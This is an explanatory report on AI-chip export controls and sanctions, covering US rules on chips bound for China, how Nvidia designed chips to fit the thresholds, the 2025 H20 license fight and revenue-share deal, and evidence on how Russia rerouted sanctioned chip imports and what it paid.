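# Sanctions and Export Controls on AI Chips as a Geopolitical Weapon

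## How a government cuts off AI chips

An export control forbids firms to send listed goods or technology abroad, or requires them to get a license first. Since October 2022, the United States has applied such controls to AI chips, chiefly to keep them out of China. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which data centers use by the thousand to supply compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. In 2023, CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, described their official aim as limiting China's ability to develop advanced weapons with large AI systems. China has since responded with its own controls on rare earths, a group of metals that electronics makers need, and its regulators have barred Chinese firms from importing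 some American chips.

AI chips are unusually well suited to sanctions and export controls because very few companies can make advanced ones, and nearly all of those companies depend on some American technology.

### From a design to a data center

Nvidia, the Californian company that leads the AI chip market, owns no chip factory. Its engineers design a processor with specialized software, most of it American, and send the finished file to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. For the finest layers, it needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds.

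The wafer yields dies, the small rectangles of silicon that do the calculating. A fast die is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so each one sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which come almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the dies and memory on a common base, a step called advanced packaging. The H200, the best chip of Nvidia's Hopper generation, has one logic die and six stacks of memory, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Blackwell, the next generation, has two dies in each package, both about as large as a lithography machine can print, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. TSMC makes both generations with its 4-nanometer family of processes. One Blackwell chip therefore uses roughly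 as much silicon as two H200s, and the two products compete for the same memory and packaging lines.

Server makers mount the finished chips on boards, often eight to a board, and sell the servers to cloud companies, AI developers and governments. Many of these buyers rent out the chips over the internet, so a chip and its user may be in different countries, an arrangement called remote access.

The US government has direct authority over Nvidia, Micron and the American makers of design software. TSMC, ASML and the Korean memory firms are outside its territory, but TSMC's factories use American tools and ASML's machines contain American parts, so US law can still apply to them. Restricting sales of ASML's machines is also a way to cut off chips, because a country that cannot buy them will struggle to build a replacement for TSMC.

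Political scientists call this use of a network weaponized interdependence, which Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes as an actor exploiting its position in a network to gain bargaining power over others. Farrell and Newman (2019) introduced the idea with the example of the sanctions that the United States reimposed on Iran in 2018. Many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, including some with no presence in America, and they hurt largely because the world's banks rely on the American financial system. Earlier scholars, including Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, had expected global networks to make countries' dependence on one another more or less reciprocal, with imbalances evening out over time. Farrell and Newman argued that large networks tend to develop hubs that much of the traffic must pass through, and that a state with authority over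 a hub gains a lasting advantage over everyone who uses it.

A state can use a hub to watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman named the panopticon effect, or to cut an adversary off, which they named the chokepoint effect. Both require legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions able to use it, which large or wealthy states don't automatically have. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies had the authority and the institutions, so they could both watch adversaries and cut them off as long as they agreed with one another. On the internet, the United States could watch, but it had no institution with the power to make companies shut other countries out.

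Chips look more like finance than like the internet in how a government can restrict them. The United States has a statute and an agency for controlling exports, and several of the supply chain's hubs are in allied territory, so allied consent still matters. The licensing system also collects information, though its power to cut off supply gets most of the attention. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule on chips bound for China, requires applicants to list any remote users located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or with parent companies there.

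### The legal tools

Nearly all US controls on AI chips rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keep a list of controlled items and require licenses to export them from the United States, "reexport" them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them between parties inside a foreign country.

When a sale needs a license, whether it goes ahead depends largely on the policy officials use to review the application. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is an exceptional reason to approve, while under case-by-case review they judge each application on its facts. The policy also affects how many companies apply. When BIS moved the H200 and similar chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it forecast about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more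 likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

Whether BIS approves a sale also depends on where the chip is going and where the buyer's parent company is headquartered. CSET applied the October 2023 rules to Nvidia's H100, the H200's predecessor. BIS would probably refuse sales to China and to a Saudi subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, but approve a sale to a Saudi subsidiary of the French cloud company OVHcloud. A German subsidiary of Tencent, another Chinese group, would get case-by-case review. BIS added the headquarters test that year to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through data centers abroad, though they could still rent access to chips.

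The Entity List names foreign organizations that exporters need a license to supply, and BIS usually refuses the license. In October 2023, BIS added 13 Chinese entities involved in developing AI chips, made up of two companies and their affiliates, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

The foreign direct product rule is the main way the US turns its technology into leverage abroad. It extends US controls to goods that a foreign company makes outside the United States with American technology or equipment. If a Chinese firm uses American software to design a powerful AI chip and wants TSMC to make it, the firm needs a BIS license just to send TSMC the design file, even though the chip would never enter the United States. If TSMC goes ahead without a license, it may become party to the violation.

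This puts the foundry in an awkward spot, since, as CSET pointed out, foundries have no technology for screening a design file against the performance limits and mostly rely on what customers tell them. BIS has since shifted the burden. Under the text in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under the strictest controls. It can escape the presumption if an approved or authorized designer vouches for the chip's performance, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company attests that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. (Chips without high-bandwidth memory get a higher ceiling in later years.)

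Sanctions differ from export controls, though newspapers often use the words interchangeably. A sanction targets a named country, company or person and can restrict trade, finance or both. In the United States, the Treasury runs most financial sanctions. If it blocks a bank, the bank has trouble paying for wheat as well as for chips. An export control applies to particular goods. An H200 is controlled whoever owns it, but a Chinese company that cannot buy one may still hold dollars and sell toys to the United States. The Entity List falls between the two because it names organizations, as a sanction does, but restricts only what they may receive. Governments can use sanctions and export controls together, as they did against Russia in 2022.

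### How the rules measure a chip

A control on "advanced" chips needs a definition of advanced. The American one rests on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of speed adjusted for the precision of the numbers that the chip works with:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding a third. AI models consist largely of this operation. Manufacturers count it as two operations, so the formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2, and the result is usually the speed on the datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Chips tend to run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so the formula multiplies by bit length to make speeds measured in different formats comparable. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second at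 8 bits has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits.

If different number formats give different results, the highest result counts. The speed used must be the one for "dense" calculations. Datasheets commonly list a "sparse" speed, often twice as high, which a chip reaches only by skipping zeros.

Speed alone would leave a gap, since a buyer could string together many chips that each fall just short of the limit. Lowering the limit for everything would catch old data-center chips and gaming cards that BIS had no wish to control. The agency's answer was a second measure:

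$$\text{Performance density} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{die area in mm}^2}$$

The chip area used to calculate performance density includes only logic dies made with modern, three-dimensional transistors. CSET describes this density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is, because better designs and better factories get more computation out of the same area of silicon.

For data-center chips, the strictest category covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if its density is 5.92 or more. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 on an 800-square-millimeter die has a density of 5 and falls outside that category. With the same TPP on a 600-square-millimeter die, the density would be 6.67 and the chip would fall inside it. A less strict category covers chips with a density below 5.92 if they have a TPP of at least 2,400 but under 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600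 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia lists the H200's speed as 3,958 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, with sparsity. The dense speed is half that, 1,979 trillion, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. For Blackwell, Nvidia publishes figures for boards of eight chips. A board of B200s reaches 72,000 trillion dense operations a second at 4 bits, or 9,000 trillion per chip, and a board of the newer B300s reaches 108,000 trillion, or 13,500 trillion per chip. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* quotes an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that the H20, a Hopper chip Nvidia cut down for the Chinese market, has a TPP of 2,368, which implies 296 trillion operations a second at 8 bits.

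| Chip | Dense speed (trillion operations per second) | Bit length | TPP | Multiple of the H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 8 | 2,368 | 1 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 6.7 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 9,000 | 4 | 36,000 | 15.2 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 | 22.8 |

The figures in the Blackwell rows depend somewhat on the chips' configuration. Tom's Hardware lists 10,000 and 15,000 trillion operations per second for the same two chips, which would raise their TPP to 40,000 and 60,000.

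Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the limits. Its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, and its Hopper die, at more than 740 square millimeters, is large enough to keep it below the density limit of 3.2 as well. The US government later required a license for it anyway. The H200 is far above every threshold. In January 2026, a BIS rule set a new TPP threshold of 21,000. The H200 falls below it and is eligible for case-by-case review, but both Blackwell chips exceed it and are not eligible.

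TPP is an imperfect measure of a chip's usefulness. The B300 scores 50% higher than the B200 only because TPP counts the number format that gives the highest score. At 8 bits, which the Institute for Progress found to be more common than 4 bits in leading labs' work in late 2025, both chips score 36,000 by Nvidia's figures. TPP also ignores memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, which usually limits how fast a finished model can answer users. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of 12,032, less than a quarter below the H200's, but its bandwidth is a third lower, at 3.2 terabytes a second against 4.8. The 2026 rule therefore set a ceiling on bandwidth as well as TPP.

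### Who gains and who pays

A ban's effect on the seller and other buyers depends on whether the factories are running at full capacity. Suppose they can make 100,000 chips a year and all of them sell for $30,000 each, with 20,000 going to the country that is about to lose access. After the ban, the remaining buyers will take those 20,000 chips only if the price drops, say to $25,000. The seller still ships 100,000 chips, but its revenue falls from $3 billion to $2.5 billion, and buyers elsewhere get more chips at a lower price.

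In the excluded country, the price rises instead. Some buyers there would have paid far more than $30,000. If smugglers still bring in a few thousand chips, those buyers bid against one another, and the price might climb to $45,000. The smuggler's margin is the gap between that price and the price outside the country, so an effective ban also makes smuggling profitable.

A ban has a different effect when factories have spare capacity. Suppose they could make 150,000 chips, but the seller can sell only 100,000 at $30,000 each. If the ban blocks 20,000 of those sales, no other buyers are waiting for the chips, so sales fall to 80,000 and revenue falls from $3 billion to $2.4 billion. The remaining buyers pay about what they paid before. The ban still denies chips to its target, but it doesn't help customers at home, and the seller has less money to design its next chip.

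Nvidia does not auction its chips, so customers wait when supply runs short. A ban may then shorten the wait for other buyers without visibly changing the price. American rule-makers have tended to focus on such delays. BIS's 2026 rule requires an exporter to certify that sales to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States or divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

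Outsiders can't easily tell whether making chips for China is reducing supply for the United States and its allies at a given moment. The Institute for Progress wrote that if supply is constrained, every Hopper chip made for China comes at the expense of Blackwell production for the United States and its allies. Supply constraints can ease over several years, because foundries and memory makers add capacity when they expect demand to last.

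The effect of a ban depends on how many chips the target country can make itself. If domestic factories could fill the gap, a ban would mostly give them more customers. The Institute for Progress estimated that China's output of AI chips in 2025 was between 1 and 4 percent of American production, and concluded that imports would add to China's compute without displacing much local supply. The case for strict controls depends heavily on that estimate, but China's output is changing.

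### What BIS can do alone, and what takes Congress

BIS can change its rules very quickly because ECRA exempts it from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and wait for comments. The January 2026 change for the H200 took effect on the day it appeared in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The agency can add a company to the Entity List, change a performance threshold or switch a country from presumed denial to case-by-case review, all without a vote, and it can undo any of these just as quickly. A buyer or seller planning a data center three years ahead has to allow for both new changes and reversals.

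Congress can mandate export controls by law instead of leaving the choice to the executive branch. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Indiana Republican Jim Banks introduced with five senators from both parties, would add a section to ECRA under which BIS must require a license for advanced chips going to countries of concern such as China. BIS would also have to deny any application without a certificate that American customers had the first chance to buy. The bill would write the TPP and density thresholds from BIS's own rules into law. BIS could add new technical parameters only after 36 months, and only after public notice and comment. Such a statute would bind later administrations until Congress changed it, but it would be slow to adapt to new chips, and Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year.

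Few bills get that far on their own. A stand-alone bill normally has to clear a committee in each chamber, get time for debate on the floor, and in the Senate often win 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Sponsors therefore try to attach their measures to a larger bill that is almost certain to pass, usually the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy for the armed forces and authorizes their spending. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. Members dislike voting against it and presidents rarely veto it, so members add amendments that are only loosely connected to defense. ECRA became law as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019.

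Sponsors who add an export control to a larger bill risk losing it in negotiations. The House and the Senate each pass their own version of the bill, and a small group of senior members then negotiates a single text, largely in private. They can drop an amendment that one chamber has already approved, and the final vote is on the whole package. An export control can therefore become law or be dropped without a separate vote in either chamber.

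## The 2022 controls and the chips Nvidia built to fit them

The United States first restricted Nvidia's best AI chips in August 2022, when it required the company to get a license before selling the A100 or its successor, the H100, to China or Russia. A general rule followed in October. Over the next three years, Nvidia designed chips to stay within the published limits, and officials twice changed the controls to cover them.

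The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) justified the October rule mainly on military grounds. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to run autonomous systems for work such as jamming and signals intelligence, and to improve the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also cited China's use of AI to track its own citizens. Existing controls generally restricted Americans from supporting foreign weapons programs only if they knew they were doing so. BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" had weakened these controls by making it harder to tell which goods were for military use. The new chip limits therefore applied to every buyer in China, and BIS would review most license applications under a presumption of denial.

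### A limit with two conditions

A chip needed a license only if it had a calculating speed, or TPP, of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. For the second limit, BIS counted traffic in both directions but excluded traffic between a processor and its own working memory. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow connections leave expensive processors idle.

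The A100 was right at the limits, with a TPP of 4,992 and a connection speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia had to lower only one of the two numbers to sell in China again. It cut the connection speed to 400 gigabytes a second to turn the A100 into the A800, and made the H800 by cutting the H100's from 900 to 400. Both new chips kept their full speed on the low-precision arithmetic that AI models mostly use.

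The slower connections did not affect models small enough to run on one chip. They slowed large training runs, but engineers could reduce the delay by having the chips calculate while data was in transit.

### The 2023 revision

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the rule in October 2023. According to its summary, the agency dropped the connection speed from the test and added a limit on performance density to "preempt future workarounds." The first change alone brought the A800 and the H800 under the controls, since both had a TPP above 4,800. BIS said it wanted to control chips that fell below the 2022 limits but "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications," Export Compliance Daily reported. Exporters also had to notify BIS before shipping some chips just below the new limits to China.

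In a filing that month, Nvidia (2023) listed the A800 and H800 among the products that now needed a license, along with some less powerful data-center chips and the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. The requirement also covered dozens of countries besides China, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

China's share of Nvidia's data-center revenue fell from as much as a quarter to a "mid-single-digit percentage" by February 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Nvidia's net profit still rose 581% to $29.8 billion in the year to January 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. Demand for AI chips far exceeded supply, so Nvidia could sell elsewhere what it could no longer sell in China.

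Nvidia then offered Chinese customers three new chips, the H20, L20 and L2. The H20 was the most important, and 德正 (2025), a journalist at the German broadcaster DW, put its share of Nvidia's revenue in China at 80%.

### Why the H20 was slow at training and fast at answering

To fit under the 2023 limits, Nvidia cut the H20's calculating speed to about 15% of the H100's. It had no need to cut anything else. BIS no longer limited connection speed, so the H20 got the H100's full 900 gigabytes a second. BIS had never limited memory bandwidth, and there the H20 was faster than the H100. Nvidia's specifications for the server versions of the chips show how each design followed the rule then in force:

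| Chip | TPP | Chip-to-chip bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | License needed for China since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | August 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 | August 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 | October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | April 2025 |

Memory bandwidth matters most during inference, when a finished model is answering users. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), each stored in 8 bits, fills 70 gigabytes. It writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory for every token. The H20 can do that about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times. Each token also takes roughly 140 billion operations, and the H20 can perform 296 trillion a second, enough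 for about 2,100 tokens. With a single user, the H20's processor is therefore idle most of the time, and the chip answers about a fifth faster than the H100.

Companies usually serve many users at once, because fetching the model once can produce a token for each of them. In this example, calculating speed starts to limit the H20 at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44. Long conversations shift the advantage back toward the H20, because each chip must also fetch a stored record of every conversation.

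Training is different because the developer already has all the text. The chip can apply each parameter it fetches to thousands of tokens before fetching the next, so calculating speed usually limits it more than memory does. The H20 would take 6.7 times as long as an H100 to do the same work.

BIS had written its limits with training in mind, but the H20 became more valuable as the industry shifted toward inference. On Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* in May 2025, chief financial officer Colette Kress said AI workloads had "transitioned strongly to inference."

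### Do thresholds defeat themselves?

One objection to published thresholds is that engineers will design to them, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H800. For about a year, Chinese companies could legally buy these chips, which calculated as fast as the ones BIS had banned.

Defenders of thresholds can reply that a chip designed to pass is still a worse chip, so the buyer pays more for each unit of work. This is true of the H20 when it is used for training. A company would need 6.7 H20s to match the arithmetic throughput of one H100. Even if each H20 cost half as much as an H100, the company would pay more than three times as much for the chips, and it would also need more servers, cabling and floor space. A rule like this makes training much more expensive, which can slow a rival down without stopping it.

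The reply is weaker for the A800, which raised costs only when many chips had to work together. It fails for the H20 on inference with few simultaneous users or very long conversations, where a half-price H20 would be cheaper per answer than an H100. A threshold raises the cost only of work that depends on the quantity it limits. BIS had limited calculating speed, but a growing share of AI work worldwide depended on memory.

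Some Chinese companies may have paid the extra cost and trained on H20s anyway. The 2022 rule also required a license for certain goods bound for a supercomputer in China, even if the chips were below the performance limits. A group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* alleged that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility where it trained a large model, "very likely in breach" of the supercomputer restrictions. The group made a similar allegation about the machine on which DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model.

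### The April 2025 license requirement

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's (2025) filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its connection speed or a combination of the two. This closed the gap in the earlier rules, since Nvidia could no longer get around them by cutting calculating speed further and keeping the fast memory. Officials told the company they were worried that H20s would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and on April 14 they said the requirement would last indefinitely.

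Nvidia warned investors to expect charges of up to $5.5 billion. Nvidia (2025) recorded a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter that ended on April 27, for H20s it could no longer sell and materials it had committed to buy. It sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement arrived, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8.0 billion more in H20 sales the next quarter, which would bring lost sales to roughly $10.5 billion in less than four months. For comparison, Nvidia's revenue from China in the previous fiscal year was $17.11 billion, or 13% of its total, according to TechTarget.

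The charge cut Nvidia's quarterly gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, from 71.3% to 61.0%. Total revenue still rose 69% from a year earlier, to $44.1 billion.

Nvidia had also lost Chinese sales in 2023, but it avoided a loss on this scale because the banned chips were similar to ones that customers elsewhere wanted. Kress told investors that the H20 had no market outside China and that the government had given Nvidia no grace period to sell its inventory. Richard Windsor, an analyst quoted by Mobile World Live, also doubted that Nvidia could sell such a slow chip elsewhere. Nvidia had become more vulnerable to the next rule change by designing a chip around one country's rules.

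### Buying ahead of the deadline

Buyers who expect a ban have reason to stock up. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s due that year, and the rest was for delivery in 2024. BIS revised its rule in October 2023, before Nvidia could deliver the 2024 orders.

In 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in about ten weeks. Nvidia (2026) later reported that customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong, bought $9.7 billion of its products of all kinds in the quarter that ended in April 2025 and $4.0 billion in the next quarter.

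Not all of the spring buying was stockpiling. If customers had only been buying early, Nvidia should have expected weak sales the next quarter, but it had expected to sell about $8 billion of H20s. Demand was evidently still growing, though buyers who feared a later deadline may have been stockpiling all along.

Stockpiles delay a ban's effect because a data center can run for years on chips it already has. Governments can limit stockpiling by acting without warning. The lack of a grace period in April 2025 was expensive for Nvidia, but also kept $2.5 billion of finished orders from reaching China that month.

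### A license for 15% of sales

The Trump administration reversed course in July 2025 and signaled that it might allow H20 sales again as part of a truce in its trade war with China, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia responded by ordering 300,000 more H20s from TSMC, according to a Reuters report cited in DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* (2025). One person familiar with the order said strong Chinese demand had persuaded the company not to rely on its existing stock alone.

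In August, President Trump announced that Nvidia could have its licenses if it gave the US government 15% of the revenue. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, got the same terms for its MI308 chip. Trump had first asked for 20%, and he called the H20 "obsolete," according to Fortune (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) calculated that the government's share would have been $1.1 billion on the $7.1 billion of H20s Nvidia had planned to sell in the quarter to April.

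The deal was hard to reconcile with the stated purpose of the controls. In April, officials had restricted the H20 because it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and a payment to the Treasury does not reduce that risk. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, argued that the US was using the arrangement to tell China and America's allies that its security principles were "negotiable for the right fee."

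The deal may also have been illegal. Under the Export Control Reform Act, "no fee may be charged in connection with" an export license application. Several former officials cited that passage in interviews with Export Compliance Daily. A BIS official noted that the licenses did not mention the payment, which might let the government argue that the two were separate. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, rejected that distinction because Trump had openly presented the licenses and the money as a trade. No court appears to have interpreted the ban on fees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

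Dong also argued that the payment was a tax, which only Congress can impose. Agencies may charge for the cost of a service, but the cost of reviewing a license doesn't rise with the value of the chips. The payment may also violate the Constitution's Export Clause, which forbids any tax or duty on "Articles exported from any State." The government has a better defense on this point. TSMC makes the H20 in Taiwan, and the chips ship from there, so they may not count as exports from an American state. The Supreme Court has never directly decided the question.

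Nvidia and AMD had little reason to sue, because they might have lost their licenses if they won. Dong suggested that rival chipmakers, cloud companies and other Nvidia customers could sue instead, arguing that the licenses had harmed their business. The White House admitted in August that it was still working out the deal's legality and mechanics, as Tom's Hardware reported. It never published a rule. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report*, officials only "expressed an expectation" that the government would receive 15% or more.

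### Beijing tells companies not to buy

China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, to explain alleged security risks in the H20 and submit supporting documents, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace body summons Nvidia for H20 chip security risks* (2025). The regulator was concerned that someone abroad might be able to track the chips or shut them down. Nvidia denied that its products had any "backdoor" for remote access or control, Qian (2025) reported in *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*.

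The regulator could cite proposals in Washington to support its concern. In May, Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill to require location checks on export-controlled AI chips to detect smuggling. The bill gave Chinese officials a reason to ask about future American chips, though it was not evidence that the H20 contained such a feature.

Over the following weeks, Chinese authorities sent a range of companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The advice was strongest for government and national security work. The notices were not an outright ban, according to a fuller version of the story in Advisor Perspectives (2025). Officials also asked technology companies to justify ordering H20s instead of Chinese-made chips, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Tom's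 Hardware. Such pressure can work without a formal ban because large Chinese companies depend on their regulators' goodwill.

The advice seems to have worked. Nvidia's total H20 revenue under the August licenses was about $60 million, according to its annual report, less than 1% of what it had planned to sell in the quarter to April. The US government's 15% share of that would be $9 million. In November 2025, Kress said large orders had "never materialized" and blamed both geopolitics and growing competition in China, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). Her explanation doesn't establish how much of the drop Beijing caused, since some customers may have preferred Chinese chips or hoped for a better American one.

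Until 2025, Nvidia needed to satisfy only Washington's limits to sell in China. In its annual report, published in early 2026, it wrote that it could not offer a competitive data-center chip that both Washington and Beijing would approve. The H200, which Washington later licensed for China, faced the same problem.

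## Chip sanctions on Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies cut it off from almost all modern chips. This embargo was much broader than the controls on China that followed in October, and its effects are easier to measure. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, but researchers obtained customs records of individual shipments through the end of 2023.

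### The embargo

*Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) counts 45 jurisdictions that adopted sanctions, including the United States, the EU countries, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China and Turkey did not join.

BIS also applied the foreign direct product rule to all of Russia. The rule covers goods made abroad with American technology, and its best-known earlier use was against a single company, Huawei. BIS exempted countries that had adopted similar controls, which gave allies a reason to join.

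TSMC stopped supplying its Russian partners almost immediately, according to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2023). In June 2022, Taiwan barred its companies from sending Russia any chip with a clock speed above 25 megahertz, more than 144 pins or a 32-bit arithmetic unit. An ordinary laptop processor runs at thousands of megahertz. The October rule for China, by contrast, covered only chips far more powerful than laptop processors.

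The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan later agreed on a Common High Priority list of 50 types of goods that Russia needs for its weapons. Integrated circuits are in the top tier, and lower tiers include radio equipment, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools. Each type has a standard customs code, so researchers can track its trade from country to country.

### How much still got through

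*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) compared Russian imports that were sanctioned with those that were not, before and after the invasion of Ukraine. It estimated that sanctioned imports fell by 55% relative to unsanctioned ones on average through 2023, and by nearly 72% by December 2023.

Meanwhile, imports of the same products from countries friendly to Russia rose by almost 150%. Almost all of the increase was rerouted goods, according to Russian customs forms, which record both where a shipment came from and where the goods were made. About two-thirds of the increase came from factories in the countries that had imposed the sanctions. Russia's total imports of sanctioned products fell by 27%, so the new routes made up for about half of the loss.

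Chupilkin and colleagues, some of them at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, tracked goods by trademark instead. Their data count a phone designed in California and assembled in China as Western even if it never enters a Western country. Direct sales of Western brands to Russia fell by about 70%. For industrial goods and those with military uses, middlemen in neutral countries replaced about 20% of the lost trade, and other brands replaced another 20 to 40%. The total share replaced is close to Egorov and colleagues' estimate, but the two groups disagree on how much Russia switched to non-Western products.

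The routes varied by product. China's share of Russia's high-priority imports rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a quarterly report from the KSE Institute in Kyiv. Before the war, Russia bought most of its top-tier chips through the Netherlands, usually about $20 million worth a month. It bought $63 million worth in December 2021, apparently to stock up, according to the report's first edition (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026). Hong Kong, which re-exports electronics from all over the world, became the main replacement route for chips.

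Turkey's sales of sanctioned products to Russia more than tripled between 2021 and 2023. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan belong to a customs union with Russia, so a trader can import electronics there as civilian goods and send them on to Russia without a customs inspection. Other exporters addressed goods to Russia's neighbors and shipped them across Russia, where some of the goods disappeared. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov detected the missing goods in *The Eurasian Roundabout* by looking for exports that the destination country never recorded as imports.

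Trade with third countries can grow without evasion, because Western firms that lose the Russian market look for customers elsewhere and Russia looks for other suppliers. *Dodging Trade Sanctions?* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner, 2025) allowed for this by comparing countries friendly to Russia with neutral ones, since neither group had joined the embargo. After the invasion, the friendly countries became 20 percentage points more likely than the neutral ones to export a given high-priority product to Russia. Western countries also became 4 percentage points more likely to export such products to the friendly countries. The two increases together are hard to explain without evasion.

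Estimates of Russia's total supply conflict. KSE Institute's *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024) put the fall in high-priority imports at only 10% in the first ten months of 2023. The institute's 2026 reports put it at more than half for an extended period, but they rely on what other countries say they sold to Russia, and sellers who fear sanctions have reason to hide shipments. For top-tier chips, the two kinds of record even point in opposite directions. Partner countries reported a sharp drop, but Russian customs recorded about $200 million a month in mid-2023, up from $50 million to $150 million before the war, according to *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?*

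Higher prices explain part of that increase. Russia paid an average of $1,400 per kilogram of chips in 2022 and $2,700 in 2023, according to the analysis site Re: Russia. Chips that cost $200 million at the 2023 price would have cost about $104 million at the 2022 price. Russia may therefore have been importing roughly as many chips as before the war and paying about twice as much for them.

### What Russia paid

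In *From Sanctions to Price Surges* (2025), Korhonen and Simola of BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, measured the markup by comparing sanctioned and unsanctioned goods before and after the invasion. Between 2021 and 2024, Chinese exporters raised their prices for controlled goods by an average of 87% for Russia but only 9% for other countries, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025).

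Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, tried to find out who received the extra money. For high-priority goods from countries outside the coalition, they estimated that exporters raised their own prices by about 45%. The ratio between the price at the Russian border, which includes freight and insurance, and the exporter's price then rose by about 53%. The two increases multiply:

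$$1.45 \times 1.53 \approx 2.22$$

If freight cost almost nothing before the war, a part that sold for $100 then would now leave the exporter at $145 and reach Russia at $222. The economists found no clear evidence that the cost of re-exporting Western goods explained the rise in exporters' prices. They concluded that sellers had mostly raised their profit margins, which they could do because Western competitors had left.

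In *The Impact of Semiconductor Sanctions on Russia*, the historian Chris Miller worked from customs data with the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a research group, and found that Russia was paying nearly twice the pre-war price for chips.

| Study | Goods | Comparison | Extra paid by Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin and colleagues | Western brands | Price trend for neutral brands of the same product | About 25% |
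| Korhonen and Simola | Controlled goods from China | Chinese prices in 2021 | 87% |
| Miller | Chips | Pre-war price | Nearly 100% |
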